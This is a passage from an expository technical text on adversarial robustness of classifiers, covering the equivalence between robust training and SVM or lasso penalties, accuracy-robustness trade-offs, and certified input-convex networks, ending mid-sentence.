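The right-hand side is the SVM objective with λ = c. Moving an example by s raises its hinge loss by at most s‖w‖⋆, so the whole budget raises the total by at most c‖w‖⋆. The attacker can always reach this bound. Because the data are not separable, at least one example is on the wrong side of the boundary or exactly on it, so its hinge loss is already positive. Using the entire budget on that example raises the total by exactly c‖w‖⋆.

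If the classes don't overlap, the equality can fail. When all the margins are well above 1, the attacker uses part of the budget before causing any loss, so the SVM objective is only an upper bound on the worst loss.

The usual attack can move each input up to a given radius, regardless of how far it moves the others. The attacker in the theorem instead has one budget, c, shared across all examples. With 1,000 examples and c = 10, the attacker can move one example by 10 or all of them by 0.01. Moving every example by 0.1 would take a budget of 100. The equality therefore does not show that an SVM with λ = 10 is robust at a radius of 0.1, or at any other fixed radius on new inputs. Ginodi's abstract omits the shared budget and describes the attacker as moving points within a ball of fixed radius, although the thesis later states the budget.

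Xu and colleagues chose the shared budget because they regard attacks that perturb every example at full strength as too pessimistic a model of noise, and because they want to explain why SVMs do well on ordinary new data. In their proof, they treat the test set as a perturbed copy of the training set. As both sets grow, almost every test example can be paired with a nearby training example of the same label, and the penalty accounts for the small displacement between them. This result supports using an SVM for standard accuracy but is little evidence about robust accuracy.

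### Experimental comparisons

Salehi and Hassibi compare the SVM with robust training when the radii are unequal, a case in which the two should differ. Their robust max-margin classifier minimises ‖w‖₂ subject to y(w·x) ≥ 1 + εᵢ‖w‖₂, where εᵢ is the radius for example i. Less reliable examples, which have larger radii, must therefore lie farther from the boundary. If a constant b is added to w·x, a negative example at 0 with radius 1 and a positive example at 10 with radius 3 give a threshold of 4, whereas the SVM's threshold would be 5.

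The experiment used 100 training examples with 40 features, drawn from a Gaussian distribution. 40% of the examples were perturbed, all with the same limit on perturbation size. Averaged over 20 trials, the robust classifier and the support vector machine had similar errors when the perturbations were small, and the robust classifier had lower errors when they were large. This is evidence about corrupted training data when the learner knows which examples are unreliable and by how much. The learner does not get that information from an attacker who alters new inputs.

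Tanaka, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two classifiers on real data in *An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization*. They used 100 samples from a wine quality data set, 50 for training and 50 for testing. They trained an ordinary SVM with penalties of different strengths, and a robust counterpart with no separate penalty at different levels of perturbation. Each example had its own perturbation set, defined by a limit on t − ln t − 1 rather than by a norm ball, where t is the altered measurement divided by the recorded one. This limit keeps every measurement positive. For a single measurement, a limit of 0.1 allows values from about 0.62 to 1.52 times the recorded one.

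Increasing the level of perturbation changed test accuracy in much the same way as strengthening the SVM's penalty. This agrees with the relation between λ and ε for norm balls, although that relation does not strictly apply to the perturbation set used here. With 50 test samples, one wine changes the accuracy by 2 points, so the experiment could not detect a small difference. It also measured accuracy only on unaltered wines.

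Ginodi's thesis tests a milder adversary on larger data sets. It replaces each training point with a Gaussian cloud, lets the adversary choose the cloud's shape within a limit on its total variance, and minimises the expected hinge loss. On 6,000 test images of handwritten digits, this method got 92.78% right and an SVM got 92.85%. On 1,190 gene sequences, the method got 89.08% and the SVM 89.5%, and on 78 wines both got 92.31%. Ginodi attributes the SVM's slight advantage to a looser loss function for problems with more than two classes, not to the robustness requirement. These experiments give no sign that this kind of robust training gives much lower standard accuracy than an SVM, but they don't show how much it improves accuracy under attack.

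### The parallel with lasso and ridge regression

The same relation between attacks and penalties appears in linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. Lasso regression adds λ‖w‖₁ to the mean squared error, and tends to set many weights to exactly zero. Ridge regression adds λ‖w‖₂², which shrinks the weights but rarely removes any. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, show that the worst squared error on one example is

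(|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖⋆)²

The dual norm is ℓ1 under ℓ∞ attack, as in lasso, and ℓ2 under ℓ2 attack, as in ridge. Expanding the robust squared loss (|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖⋆)² gives the ordinary squared error, a term 2ε|y − w·x|‖w‖⋆ and a term ε²‖w‖⋆². The second term is larger for examples that the model predicts badly, so the penalty depends on the example, as in the robust hinge loss.

Using data from 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, Ribeiro and colleagues found that ℓ∞ adversarial training and lasso produced almost indistinguishable weights as the radius and the penalty varied. The weights from ℓ2 adversarial training resembled those from ridge regression, except that the adversarial weights became exactly zero at large radii. They also prove that the methods can coincide when there are fewer features than examples, for suitable radii and features distributed symmetrically around zero.

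With more features than examples, a linear regression model can usually fit the training data exactly. Adversarial training then gives the exact fit with the smallest dual norm, as long as the attack radius is below a threshold that depends on the data. This is the regression version of the minimum-norm result for separable classes. A mismatch between the norms also matters in regression, because the bound on the extra error of the exact fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm under ℓ∞ attack grows with the square root of the number of features.

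In *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2025), Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues compare ℓ∞ adversarial training with lasso on seven real regression data sets, under attacks of radius 0.2. Adversarial training had the higher R² (1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the mean) on all seven, from 0.64 against 0.61 on diamond prices to 0.18 against −0.37 on the abalone data. However, lasso's penalty was chosen by cross-validation for accuracy on unaltered data, and a stronger penalty might have narrowed the gap.

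Adversarial training lost little accuracy on unaltered data. When predicting the traits of 504 wheat lines from their genomes, it had an R² of 0.35, compared with 0.38 for lasso, and the ranges overlapped widely. The solver designed for the paper finished this problem in under five minutes, while a general-purpose convex solver had not converged after a day.

### What a kernel changes

A kernel SVM trains a linear classifier on transformed inputs Φ(x). It only needs to compute the kernel k(x, x′) = Φ(x)·Φ(x′), not Φ(x) itself, because the best w is a weighted sum of the transformed training examples. Training is still convex, since the score is linear in w, but the boundary can curve in the original input space.

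This can remove a loss of accuracy caused by restricting the class of classifiers, as labelling the interval from 5 to 15 as + did in the four-point example. With Φ(x) = (x, x²), the weights (20, −1) and b = −75 give the score −x² + 20x − 75, which is positive exactly on that interval.

However, the exact formula for the worst perturbation no longer applies to the input. At x = 10 the score is 25, and an attacker must move the input by 5 to change the class. In the transformed space, the distance to the boundary is 25/√401 = 1.25. Moving x by 0.062 moves Φ(x) that far, so a certificate based on this distance would be 0.062, about 80 times too small. Φ(x) moves mostly along the boundary rather than towards it, and the nearest boundary point in the transformed space does not correspond to any input.

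Xu and colleagues extend their equality to kernel SVMs, where the shared budget limits perturbations of the transformed input Φ(x). The equality holds only if the transformed classes overlap. They never do with the popular Gaussian kernel, so the SVM objective is then only an upper bound on the robust objective. Xu and colleagues also bound how far Φ(x) can move when x moves by a given ℓ2 distance, which relates the budget to changes in the input.

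For the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖₂²/(2σ²)), an ℓ2 perturbation of size ε moves Φ(x) by at most ε/σ. It therefore changes the score by at most ε‖w‖/σ, where ‖w‖ is measured in the transformed space, so σ|score|/‖w‖ is a valid ℓ2 certificate. Adding ε‖w‖/σ inside each hinge term keeps robust training convex, but training then minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss rather than the loss itself.

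## When a linear boundary causes the loss of accuracy

For two Gaussian classes of equal size, the most robust classifier of any kind is linear, so restricting training to linear boundaries does no harm. On other data, the restriction can greatly reduce accuracy. Nakkiran describes a task on which a linear classifier must lose almost all its accuracy to become robust, while a slightly non-linear one loses none.

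### Ten thousand weak features

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each of the n entries of the input independently equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49. One entry predicts the label barely better than a coin toss, but many entries together identify it. In this example, n = 10,000 and the ℓ∞ attacker has a radius of 0.5.

The obvious linear classifier adds up the entries and predicts the sign of the sum. Multiplied by the label, each entry has mean 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02 and a standard deviation very close to 1. The margin therefore has mean 200 and standard deviation 100, and the standard accuracy is Φ(2), or 97.7%. But the ℓ1 norm of the weights is 10,000, so the attacker can lower every margin by 5,000. The classifier is robust only on inputs whose margin exceeds 5,000, which is 48 standard deviations above the mean, so its robust accuracy is practically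 zero.

Random noise of the same size does little harm. If each entry shifts by an independent random amount between −0.5 and 0.5, most of the shifts cancel out, and accuracy falls only to 97.3%.

A classifier that looks at a single entry has the opposite strengths. The entry is 1 or −1 and the attacker can move it by only 0.5, so its sign never changes. Standard and robust accuracy are both 51%. Adding more entries raises the first and soon destroys the second:

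| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One entry | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| Sum of 3 entries | 51.5% | 13.3% |
| Sum of 101 entries | 58.0% | under 0.1% |
| Sum of all 10,000 | 97.7% | under 0.1% |
| Sum of all 10,000 after rounding | 97.7% | 97.7% |

The last classifier rounds each entry to 1 or −1, whichever is nearer, before adding. This removes the perturbation completely, because after the attack an entry of 1 is still at least 0.5 and an entry of −1 is still at most −0.5.

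Robustness does not require any loss of accuracy on this data. The sign of the sum is the most accurate prediction possible, and the rounding classifier makes the same predictions, which do not change under attack.

To find how much accuracy is lost by restricting the classifier to be linear, we need the most robust linear classifier. Nakkiran's model class has no constant b, and no choice of weights within it is more robust than using the single entry. An entry is favourable if it pushes the score towards the correct label. By the formula for the worst margin, the classifier is robust on an input only if the favourable entries carry more than three quarters of the total absolute weight, and the unfavourable ones less than a quarter. For any four such inputs, the unfavourable entries together carry less than the total weight, so at least one entry is favourable in all four.

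Wu and Feng (2026), in *Random partition for Tokushige's r-wise intersecting conjecture*, quote a theorem by Tokushige about collections of sets with this property. The theorem applies directly here, although it is not about classifiers. Suppose a random set includes each entry independently, with probability at most p, where p is below 3/4. If any four sets in a collection share an entry, the random set is in the collection with probability at most p. Each entry here is favourable with probability 0.51 or 0.49, depending on the sign of its weight, so robust accuracy cannot exceed 51%. Tokushige also shows that a collection reaches the maximum only if it consists of all sets containing one particular entry. The most robust linear classifier therefore predicts the sign of one entry on unchanged inputs, so its standard accuracy is also 51%.

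The cost from the class is 97.7 − 51, or about 47 points.

### The two theorems

Nakkiran's first theorem covers this task for every n and every ℓ∞ radius ε between 0.02 and 1:

- Some linear classifier has a standard error that shrinks exponentially as n grows, and so does its error under random noise of size ε.
- Every linear classifier has a robust error of at least some positive constant, which depends on ε but not on n.
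- Some non-linear classifier has a robust error that shrinks exponentially as n grows.

The paper gives the lower end of the range as 0.01 because it takes the mean of each entry times the label to be 0.01, when it is actually 0.02. This affects the second claim, because at a radius of 0.01, classifying by the sum of 10,000 entries still gives a robust accuracy of 84%, which approaches 100% as n grows.

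The constant in the second claim is small. At a radius of 0.5, Nakkiran's proof guarantees a robust error of only about 11%, whereas the argument from Tokushige's theorem gives 49%.

The second theorem describes a trade-off, but only for classifiers whose weights are all 0 or 1. For each ε in the same range there is a positive constant γ such that, for every n and every such classifier,

robust error + (standard error)^γ ≥ 1

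The proof compares bounds on the standard error and robust accuracy of a classifier that adds up k entries. All k entries are wrong with probability 0.49^k, so the standard error is at least that large. Robust accuracy is at most exp(−(ε − 0.02)²k/2), by a well-known inequality for sums of independent variables. Both expressions shrink exponentially as k grows, and γ is the power that makes them equal.

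At a radius of 0.5, γ is about 0.16. With a standard accuracy of 97.7%, the inequality then allows a robust accuracy of up to 54%, although the actual figure for the sum of all entries is practically zero. The inequality shows that robustness must eventually fall as accuracy rises, but it gives a poor estimate of how much. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) restates the result for linear classifiers in general, which is more than Nakkiran proved.

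Nakkiran offers the construction as an alternative to Tsipras and colleagues' explanation that the data make the trade-off unavoidable. Humans seem to classify images both accurately and robustly, so he assumes that robust image classifiers exist and looks for the problem in the classifiers people train.

### Is rounding just preprocessing?

Nakkiran raises an objection to his own example. The robust classifier is a linear classifier applied to cleaned-up inputs, and the cleaning is easy because each entry has only two possible values. So perhaps robustness never needs more than an ordinary classifier with a simple filter in front of it.

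His second construction shows that this does not hold in general. Let z be a random string of n bits, and let g be a function that assigns a label of 0 or 1 to each string. The input contains z and one extra entry equal to εg(z). A standard classifier can label every input correctly just by checking whether the extra entry is zero.

An attacker with radius ε can set the extra entry to zero on every input, so the classifier must compute g(z) from the bits. If ε is below 1/2, rounding recovers the bits exactly, and a classifier that rounds and then computes g has a robust accuracy of 100%. But Nakkiran chooses a g that no algorithm can predict noticeably better than guessing unless it takes time exponential in n, and he notes that a randomly chosen function has this property. Any faster classifier therefore has a robust accuracy of about 50% at best. A filter doesn't help, because it could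 make a simple classifier robust only by computing g itself.

The revealing entry is easy to spot in this version. The formal theorem uses a version that hides it by encoding everything in pairs of numbers. Each number is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so no single entry carries any information about the label. The two numbers differ by 2εg(z) in one set of pairs and by half the value of one bit of z in the other. Values wrap around at 1. The attacker erases the difference in the first set by moving each number ε towards the other in its pair. A difference of 0.5 is too large to erase when ε is below 1/8, so z is still readable.

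Nakkiran acknowledges that such a function g may never occur in practice, and suggests replacing it with one that is hard only for the classifiers under consideration, such as networks of a certain size. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) contains such an example for linear classifiers. It uses parity, which is whether the number of ones among k bits is odd or even. A fragile extra feature reveals the parity, so the accurate classifier is linear, but the robust one has to compute the parity from the bits, which no linear classifier can do for more than one bit. With two bits, a straight line can label at most three of the four combinations correctly. A small neural network can compute the parity of two bits, so a modest increase in capacity is enough in this case.

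### A limit that applies to any data

All these distributions are artificial and may have little to do with photographs. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, prove a limit that requires only that the inputs have bounded length.

They measure robustness as the average ℓ2 distance from an input to the decision boundary. Suppose the classes are equally common and a linear classifier with ‖w‖₂ = 1 makes no errors. A positive input x then lies at distance w·x + b from the boundary and a negative one at distance −(w·x + b). When we average over both classes, b cancels, which leaves half of w·(m₊ − m₋), where m₊ and m₋ are the class means. Therefore

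average distance ≤ ½‖m₊ − m₋‖₂

If b is zero and the classifier makes errors, the limit rises by at most 2M times the error rate, where M is the greatest length of any input. An accurate linear classifier therefore cannot be robust if the class means are close together, however it was trained. Fawzi and colleagues argue that image classes often have close means, because objects of one class vary so much in position and shape that averaging blurs them.

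Their example uses small square images that each contain one bright line, either vertical or horizontal. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount a in the vertical images and darker by a in the horizontal ones. The lines have the same average in both classes, so a linear classifier can reach 100% accuracy only by using this difference in brightness. For 2 × 2 images with a = 0.05, the class means differ by 0.1 in each of the four pixels, a distance of 0.2, so the average distance to the boundary is at most 0.1. A classifier that compares the total brightness with 2 achieves this maximum.

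A quadratic classifier can use the direction of the line instead. Number the pixels so that x₁ and x₂ form the left column and x₃ and x₄ the right one, from top to bottom. The score is

x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₄ = (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃)

The brightness a cancels in both differences. The score is 1 for each vertical image and −1 for each horizontal one, and the nearest point on the boundary is 0.71 away. An attacker can reach the boundary only by making two diagonally opposite pixels equal, which visibly changes the image.

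At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the quadratic classifier is correct and robust on all four images. A linear classifier can be robust on three of them if it separates one vertical image from both horizontal ones at a distance of 0.51, but it then misclassifies the other vertical image. No linear classifier can be robust on three and also classify the fourth correctly, because its average distance would then exceed 0.1. The most robust linear classifier therefore has a standard accuracy of 75%, a loss of 25 points due to the restriction to linear classifiers.

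The corresponding limit for quadratic classifiers depends on second moments, the averages of products of two pixels, instead of the means. For an error-free classifier with score xᵀAx and equally common classes, it is

average distance ≤ 2√(½K‖C₊ − C₋‖*)

where C₊ and C₋ are the two matrices of second moments, ‖·‖* is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and K limits how lopsided the positive and negative parts of A may be. In the example, ‖C₊ − C₋‖* is 2.4, although the means are only 0.2 apart. With K = 1 the limit is about 2.2, so it leaves plenty of room for the 0.71 that the quadratic classifier achieves. But it is only an upper limit, and a large value doesn't guarantee that a robust quadratic classifier exists.

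Fawzi and colleagues also trained SVMs with different kernels on two real tasks: telling the digit 4 from 5, and telling aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10. They scaled all images to length 1 and searched for the smallest perturbation that changed each prediction. The search can miss the smallest perturbation, so the true minimum may be smaller than the one they found.

| Classifier | Digits: test error | Digits: distance | Photographs: test error | Photographs: distance |
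|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 0.04 |
| Quadratic | 1.0% | 0.19 | 15.3% | 0.03 |
| Cubic | 0.6% | 0.24 | 15.0% | 0.04 |
| Narrow Gaussian kernel | 0.5% | 0.32 | 13.1% | 0.06 |

More flexible classifiers were more accurate on both the digits and the photographs. They were also more robust on the digits, but hardly more robust on the photographs. Fawzi and colleagues compare the robustness figures with the average distance from an image to the nearest one of the other class, which was 0.72 for the digits and 0.39 for the photographs. By that standard, they consider the narrow Gaussian kernel highly robust on the digits, but none of the classifiers robust on the photographs.

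The theory explains much of the linear SVM's fragility on both tasks, since half the distance between the class means was only 0.14 for the digits and 0.06 for the photographs. It doesn't explain the quadratic SVM's robustness of only 0.03 on the photographs, where the limit was 0.87. These SVMs were trained without an attacker, so there may be a much more robust quadratic classifier that this training wasn't designed to find. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the classifier type from the effect of training.

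### Binary data and the number of examples

A restricted class can also make a robust classifier harder to learn, even when the class contains one. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, study a task very close to Nakkiran's first construction. Each input has d entries, and each entry has its own hidden sign. An entry equals the label times its hidden sign with probability ½ + τ, and the negative of that product otherwise. Nakkiran's task is the case where all the hidden signs are + and τ = 0.01. In the 2018 task, the learner has to discover the signs from examples.

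If τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4), using yx from just one labelled example as the weights gives an ordinary accuracy of at least 99%, with high probability. Each weight is only slightly more likely than not to have the correct sign, but these small advantages add up over the d entries.

The same weights fail badly under ℓ∞ attack. When τ is of order d^(−1/4), the average margin is of order √d, but an attacker whose radius is also of order d^(−1/4) can reduce it by an amount of order d^(3/4). A robust linear classifier needs more examples to make its weights more reliable. Schmidt and colleagues prove that every algorithm that learns a linear classifier does little better than guessing under attack until it has about √d examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the classifier first applies a threshold to turn each entry back into 1 or −1, one example is again enough for any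 radius below 1.

The radius determines whether the loss of accuracy comes from the linear class or from training. Each entry has mean 2τ after correcting for its sign. If the radius is below 2τ, a linear classifier with every sign correct would be robust in high enough dimensions, so the loss comes from training and more data would remove it. At a radius well above 2τ, as in Nakkiran's example, the loss comes from the class because no robust linear classifier exists.

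The need for extra examples is specific to this distribution. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that, in the worst case over all distributions, robust learning requires the same number of examples as ordinary learning, up to constant factors. The two results are compatible because ordinary learning is unusually easy on the binary task but already hard in the worst case.

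Schmidt and colleagues tested thresholding on real images as well as artificial data. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, and replacing the first layer of a convolutional network with a fixed thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of examples it needed to become robust on MNIST. Even with ordinary training, the altered network was almost as robust at a radius of 0.1 as the best models of the time. The binary model therefore describes a real property of handwritten digits. But thresholding made no significant difference on the photographs in CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values.

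As the paper points out, the original network could have learned the thresholds by itself. Fixing the first layer only reduced its capacity, so the original network was held back on MNIST by training, including the limited supply of examples, and not by a lack of capacity.

### What is known about deep networks

Nakkiran's first two theorems do not limit neural networks, because even a shallow network can round. For an entry t, the expression ReLU(t + 0.5) − ReLU(t − 0.5) is 0 when t ≤ −0.5 and 1 when t ≥ 0.5. Two hidden units per entry can therefore undo any perturbation of size 0.5, and one hidden layer of 20,000 units reproduces the rounding classifier for n = 10,000. The theorems do not show whether training would find these weights, and proving that the resulting network is robust is a separate problem.

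The second construction applies to deep networks, since it covers every classifier that runs fast enough. But it only shows that such a task can exist. Nobody has shown that recognising objects in photographs involves a function that is easy to guess from fragile features but too hard for a large network to compute from robust ones.

Fawzi and colleagues derive their linear and quadratic limits from a general one, but they didn't work out its constants for deep networks. Instead they trained convolutional networks with one, two and three layers on CIFAR-10, stopping early where necessary so that all three had an error of about 35%. Adding a second layer made the network considerably more robust, but adding a third hardly helped. Adding more filters to a one-layer network had almost no effect on robustness. The networks weren't trained to be robust, and none of them was robust in absolute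 terms.

Some proofs about non-linear networks address how many parameters a network needs to memorise a given set of training points. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) shows that ReLU networks need significantly more parameters to label a whole ball around each point correctly than to label only the points, once the balls are large relative to the gap between the classes. This supports the idea that robustness requires extra capacity, but it doesn't show how accurate a smaller network could be on new inputs.

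Morris and colleagues place no restriction on the type of classifier. They assume that the two classes have continuous densities near the most accurate boundary, and that one density overtakes the other at a steady rate across it. Within any bounded region, the most robust boundary then lies within a constant times √ε of the most accurate one, or within a constant times ε if the most accurate boundary is smooth. A sufficiently flexible class of classifiers can therefore be robust at small radii without moving the boundary far. Their result for finite data is much less encouraging, because the number of examples it requires grows at least as fast as ε^(−1.5d). For d = 784 pixels and a radius of ε = 0.1, that is more than 10^1,000.

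The clearest evidence about capacity on photographs comes from an adversarially trained network in the study by Schmidt and colleagues. Under attack, the network correctly classified almost all the CIFAR-10 training images but only 47% of the test images. Without an attack, it correctly classified about 87% of the test images. The network therefore had enough capacity to be robust on its training images, but we don't know whether different weights would also make it robust on new photographs.

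## Networks restricted to convex decision regions

Unlike a linear classifier, an input-convex network can have a curved decision boundary. A short formula still certifies its predictions for one of the two classes, but the other class's decision region must be convex. How much this restriction reduces accuracy depends on the shape of the data and on whether training can find the best convex region.

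### Why non-negative weights give a convex score

Amos and colleagues build the score in layers, and *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) gives a short proof that it is convex. The proof uses the fact that adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives a convex function, as does applying a convex, non-decreasing function such as ReLU to a convex function. Units in the first hidden layer apply ReLU to a linear function of the input, so their outputs are convex whatever the signs of the first-layer weights. Each later layer adds the previous layer's outputs with non-negative weights, sometimes adds a linear function of the original input, and applies ReLU again. These steps preserve convexity, so the final score is convex.

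A negative weight can make a network's output non-convex. For example, the rounding network for Nakkiran's task computes ReLU(t + 0.5) − ReLU(t − 0.5), which rises and then levels off. A convex function cannot level off after rising, so no input-convex network can compute it.

This restriction reduces robustness on the majority task. A typical positive input has 5,100 entries of 1 and 4,900 of −1. Suppose the negative class fills a convex region that contains every input with more −1s than 1s. If an attacker lowers each of the 5,100 entries from 1 to 0.96, the input's entries sum to −4. The altered input is then a weighted average of inputs with 4,998 1s and 5,002 −1s, so it lies in the negative region. An input-convex classifier that agrees with the majority rule therefore fails under a perturbation of 0.04, while the rounding classifier withstands 0.5. The same holds if the positive region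 is convex instead, because the task is symmetric.

On other tasks the restriction does not reduce accuracy. *Fast and Reliable N-k Contingency Screening with Input-Convex Neural Networks* (2024) checks whether a power grid can keep operating after some of its components fail, and the operating conditions that pass this check form a convex set. An input-convex network can approximate any such set as closely as desired, given enough units. Pfrommer and colleagues prove a matching result for classifiers, that any closed convex set can be the region of one class, because the distance to the set is a convex score that is zero inside and positive outside.

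### The certificate from the tangent plane

A convex function never falls below any of its tangent planes. Let g be the score, and let x be an input with g(x) > 0. Then for any perturbation δ,

g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) + ∇g(x)·δ ≥ g(x) − ‖∇g(x)‖⋆‖δ‖

where ∇g(x) is the gradient, the list of slopes of g at x. The second step is the same dual-norm argument as for a linear classifier. The score stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ is below g(x)/‖∇g(x)‖⋆.

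Pfrommer and colleagues also allow a fixed transformation of the input, the feature map φ, before the convex score. They call the result a feature-convex network. If φ has Lipschitz constant L, a perturbation of size ‖δ‖ moves the features by at most L‖δ‖, so

certified radius = g(φ(x)) / (L‖∇g(φ(x))‖⋆)

Computing the certificate takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. For a linear score without a feature map, the tangent plane is the score itself, so the certificate is exact.

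The certificate, which is the score divided by its slope, can understate the distance to the boundary when the score is curved. For example, the score g(x) = x² − 1 puts the numbers from −1 to 1 in the convex class. At x = 3 the score is 8 and the slope is 6, so the certificate is 8/6 = 1.33, while the true distance is 2. The score |x| − 1 has the same decision regions, but its certificate at x = 3 is 2/1 = 2, which equals the true distance. Two input-convex networks can therefore make identical predictions and still differ in certified accuracy.

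The formula gives a valid radius only for inputs outside the convex region. The tangent plane is a lower bound on the score, and a radius for an input inside the region requires an upper bound. For example, with g(x) = x² − 1 at x = 0.5, the score is −0.75 and the slope is 1. The formula would give a radius of 0.75 / 1 = 0.75, but the boundary at x = 1 is only 0.5 away.

Pfrommer and colleagues argue that protecting one class is often enough. A spammer, for example, wants the filter to accept spam as legitimate email and has no reason to attempt the opposite. They call the protected class sensitive and report certified accuracy as a share of that class alone. Certified accuracy is usually a share of all inputs, but by that measure it could not exceed 50% here for two classes of equal size. Adding a constant to the score enlarges every certificate but lowers accuracy on the other class. To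 keep comparisons fair, they choose the constant that gives both classes the same standard accuracy.

### Separability depends on the order of the classes

A pair of classes is convexly separable if some closed convex set contains all of the second class and none of the first. The order matters. For example, suppose one class consists of the points −2 and 2, and the other of the point 0. The interval from −1 to 1 contains 0 and excludes the other two points, so a network can certify the outer class. It cannot certify the class at 0, because the convex region would then have to contain −2 and 2, and any convex set that contains both also contains 0.

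Adding |x| as a second feature removes the obstacle. The three points become (−2, 2), (0, 0) and (2, 2), and the horizontal line at height 1 separates the classes. The score 1 − |x| is linear in the new features, so it is convex in them but not in x. It is positive at 0, so the class containing 0 can now be the sensitive class.

The Lipschitz constant of this feature map is at most 2 for ℓ1, √2 for ℓ2 and 1 for ℓ∞. At x = 0 the score is 1 and the gradient has dual norm 1 in all three cases, so the certificates are 0.5, 0.71 and 1. Because the input is a single number, a perturbation has the same size in all three norms, and the true distance is 1. The feature map therefore makes the certificate loose for ℓ1 and ℓ2, even though the score is linear in the features.

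Adding |x| also does not help with every arrangement of points. Points at 1, 2 and 3 become (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and the middle one is still halfway between the other two. For colour images, Pfrommer and colleagues subtract the average value of each colour channel from x before taking the absolute value, so that the fold is in the middle of the data.

### Cats and dogs

To test separability on photographs, Pfrommer and colleagues used the 5,000 cat and 5,000 dog images in the CIFAR-10 training set. For each cat image, they searched for the weighted average of all the dog images that came closest to it in ℓ2 distance, and they did the same for each dog image with the cat images. Every reconstruction was poor, so no image is a weighted average of images from the other class. The training images are therefore convexly separable in both orders.

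The search even provides the weights for a network. For cat i, let pᵢ be the closest average of dogs, and let uᵢ be the direction from pᵢ to the cat, scaled to length 1. The score

g(x) = Σ ReLU(uᵢ·(x − pᵢ))

has one hidden unit for each cat, and all its output weights are 1, so it is convex. It is positive at every cat. It is zero at every dog, because a dog lying beyond pᵢ in the direction uᵢ would allow a closer average. An input with a score of zero counts as a dog, so this network classifies all 10,000 images correctly.

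The network can also be made robust. The absolute errors in every reconstruction summed to at least 52. Since each image has 3,072 pixel values, this implies an ℓ2 distance of at least 52/√3072 = 0.94. Subtracting 0.47 inside each ReLU then gives a network that labels every training image correctly under any ℓ2 perturbation of size 0.46.

The networks that Pfrommer and colleagues trained without a feature map did much worse:

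| Sensitive class | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 73.4% | 57.3% |
| Dogs | 77.2% | 63.9% |

On the training images, the most robust input-convex classifier at a radius of 0.46 has a standard accuracy of 100%. The missing 27 points for cats and 23 for dogs are therefore lost in training. Pfrommer and colleagues posed an open problem: to learn an input-convex ReLU network that fits these images perfectly. The weights can be written down directly, so the difficulty is getting an ordinary training method to reach weights that good.

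Pfrommer and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect fit to the training set would not guarantee good predictions on new photographs. They cite earlier findings that no CIFAR-10 test image is a weighted average of training images. A classifier that labels an image "dog" if it is a weighted average of training dogs, and "cat" otherwise, would therefore be perfect on the training set but label every test image "cat", getting 50% of a balanced test set right. *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks* (2024) reports a related experiment on unrestricted networks, using 3,000 images from each of two CIFAR-10 classes. Networks constructed to memorise the images were clearly less accurate on test images than networks trained in the usual way.

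We therefore don't know how much accuracy is lost on new photographs of cats and dogs by restricting the network to convex regions. Adding dog photographs can't shrink the smallest convex region that contains them all, so separating all possible photographs is at least as hard as separating these 10,000.

### What the theorem about random data covers

Pfrommer and colleagues suggest that high dimension explains the separability, and prove a theorem about random data to support this. Every entry of every input is an independent random number between −1 and 1, with M inputs in one class and N in the other. If the number of entries d is at least M + N, the classes are convexly separable with probability 1. For smaller d, the probability is at least

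1 − (1 − M!N!/(M + N)!)^d

CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 entries, and there are 10,000 images of cats and dogs, so only the second part applies. With 5,000 images in each class, that part guarantees a probability of only about 10^−3,005, which is effectively zero. The separability of the real images is an empirical finding.

The proof also uses only flat boundaries, which a linear classifier could produce. When d is at least M + N, a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional version of a straight line, separates the classes. Otherwise, the proof relies on finding a single entry whose values in one class are all below those in the other.

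The dot product of a random input with itself is about 3,072/3 = 1,024, while its dot product with another random input has mean 0 and standard deviation 18.5. With overwhelming probability, then, each input x can be separated from the other 9,999 by a hyperplane perpendicular to x. No input is therefore a weighted average of the others, so any assignment of labels is convexly separable.

This supports the intuition about high dimension, but it assumes independent entries, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph are similar. It also shows that separability implies little about learning, because the labels are unrelated to the inputs and a classifier that fits them perfectly would still get only half of new inputs right.

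### Accuracy and certificates on four tasks

Pfrommer and colleagues compared their networks with other certified methods on four tasks: telling 3 from 8 in MNIST, shirts from T-shirts in Fashion-MNIST, cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, and one family of malware from 24 others in the Malimg collection. Malimg represents each program as a picture with one pixel per byte.

On MNIST and Malimg, every method had high standard accuracy, and the input-convex networks needed no feature map. The feature map made little difference on Fashion-MNIST. On the cats and dogs dataset, it raised standard accuracy but generally reduced the certified radii because of the larger Lipschitz constant. It also nearly removed the difference between certifying cats and certifying dogs.

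For ℓ1 attacks, the certificates matched or exceeded those of the other methods on all four tasks, and on Malimg they were about 100 times larger than those from randomized smoothing. For ℓ2 attacks, they were generally slightly smaller than those from smoothing with Gaussian noise. For ℓ∞ attacks, they were comparable to those from smoothing, but a network designed specifically for ℓ∞ did much better on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. That network failed to learn the cats-and-dogs task at all.

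The dual norm probably explains why ℓ1 is the best case. An ℓ1 certificate divides the score by the largest absolute slope, which tends to shrink as images get bigger and each pixel matters less. An ℓ∞ certificate divides it by the sum of the absolute slopes.

The certificates are also very cheap. The average time per input, in seconds, was:
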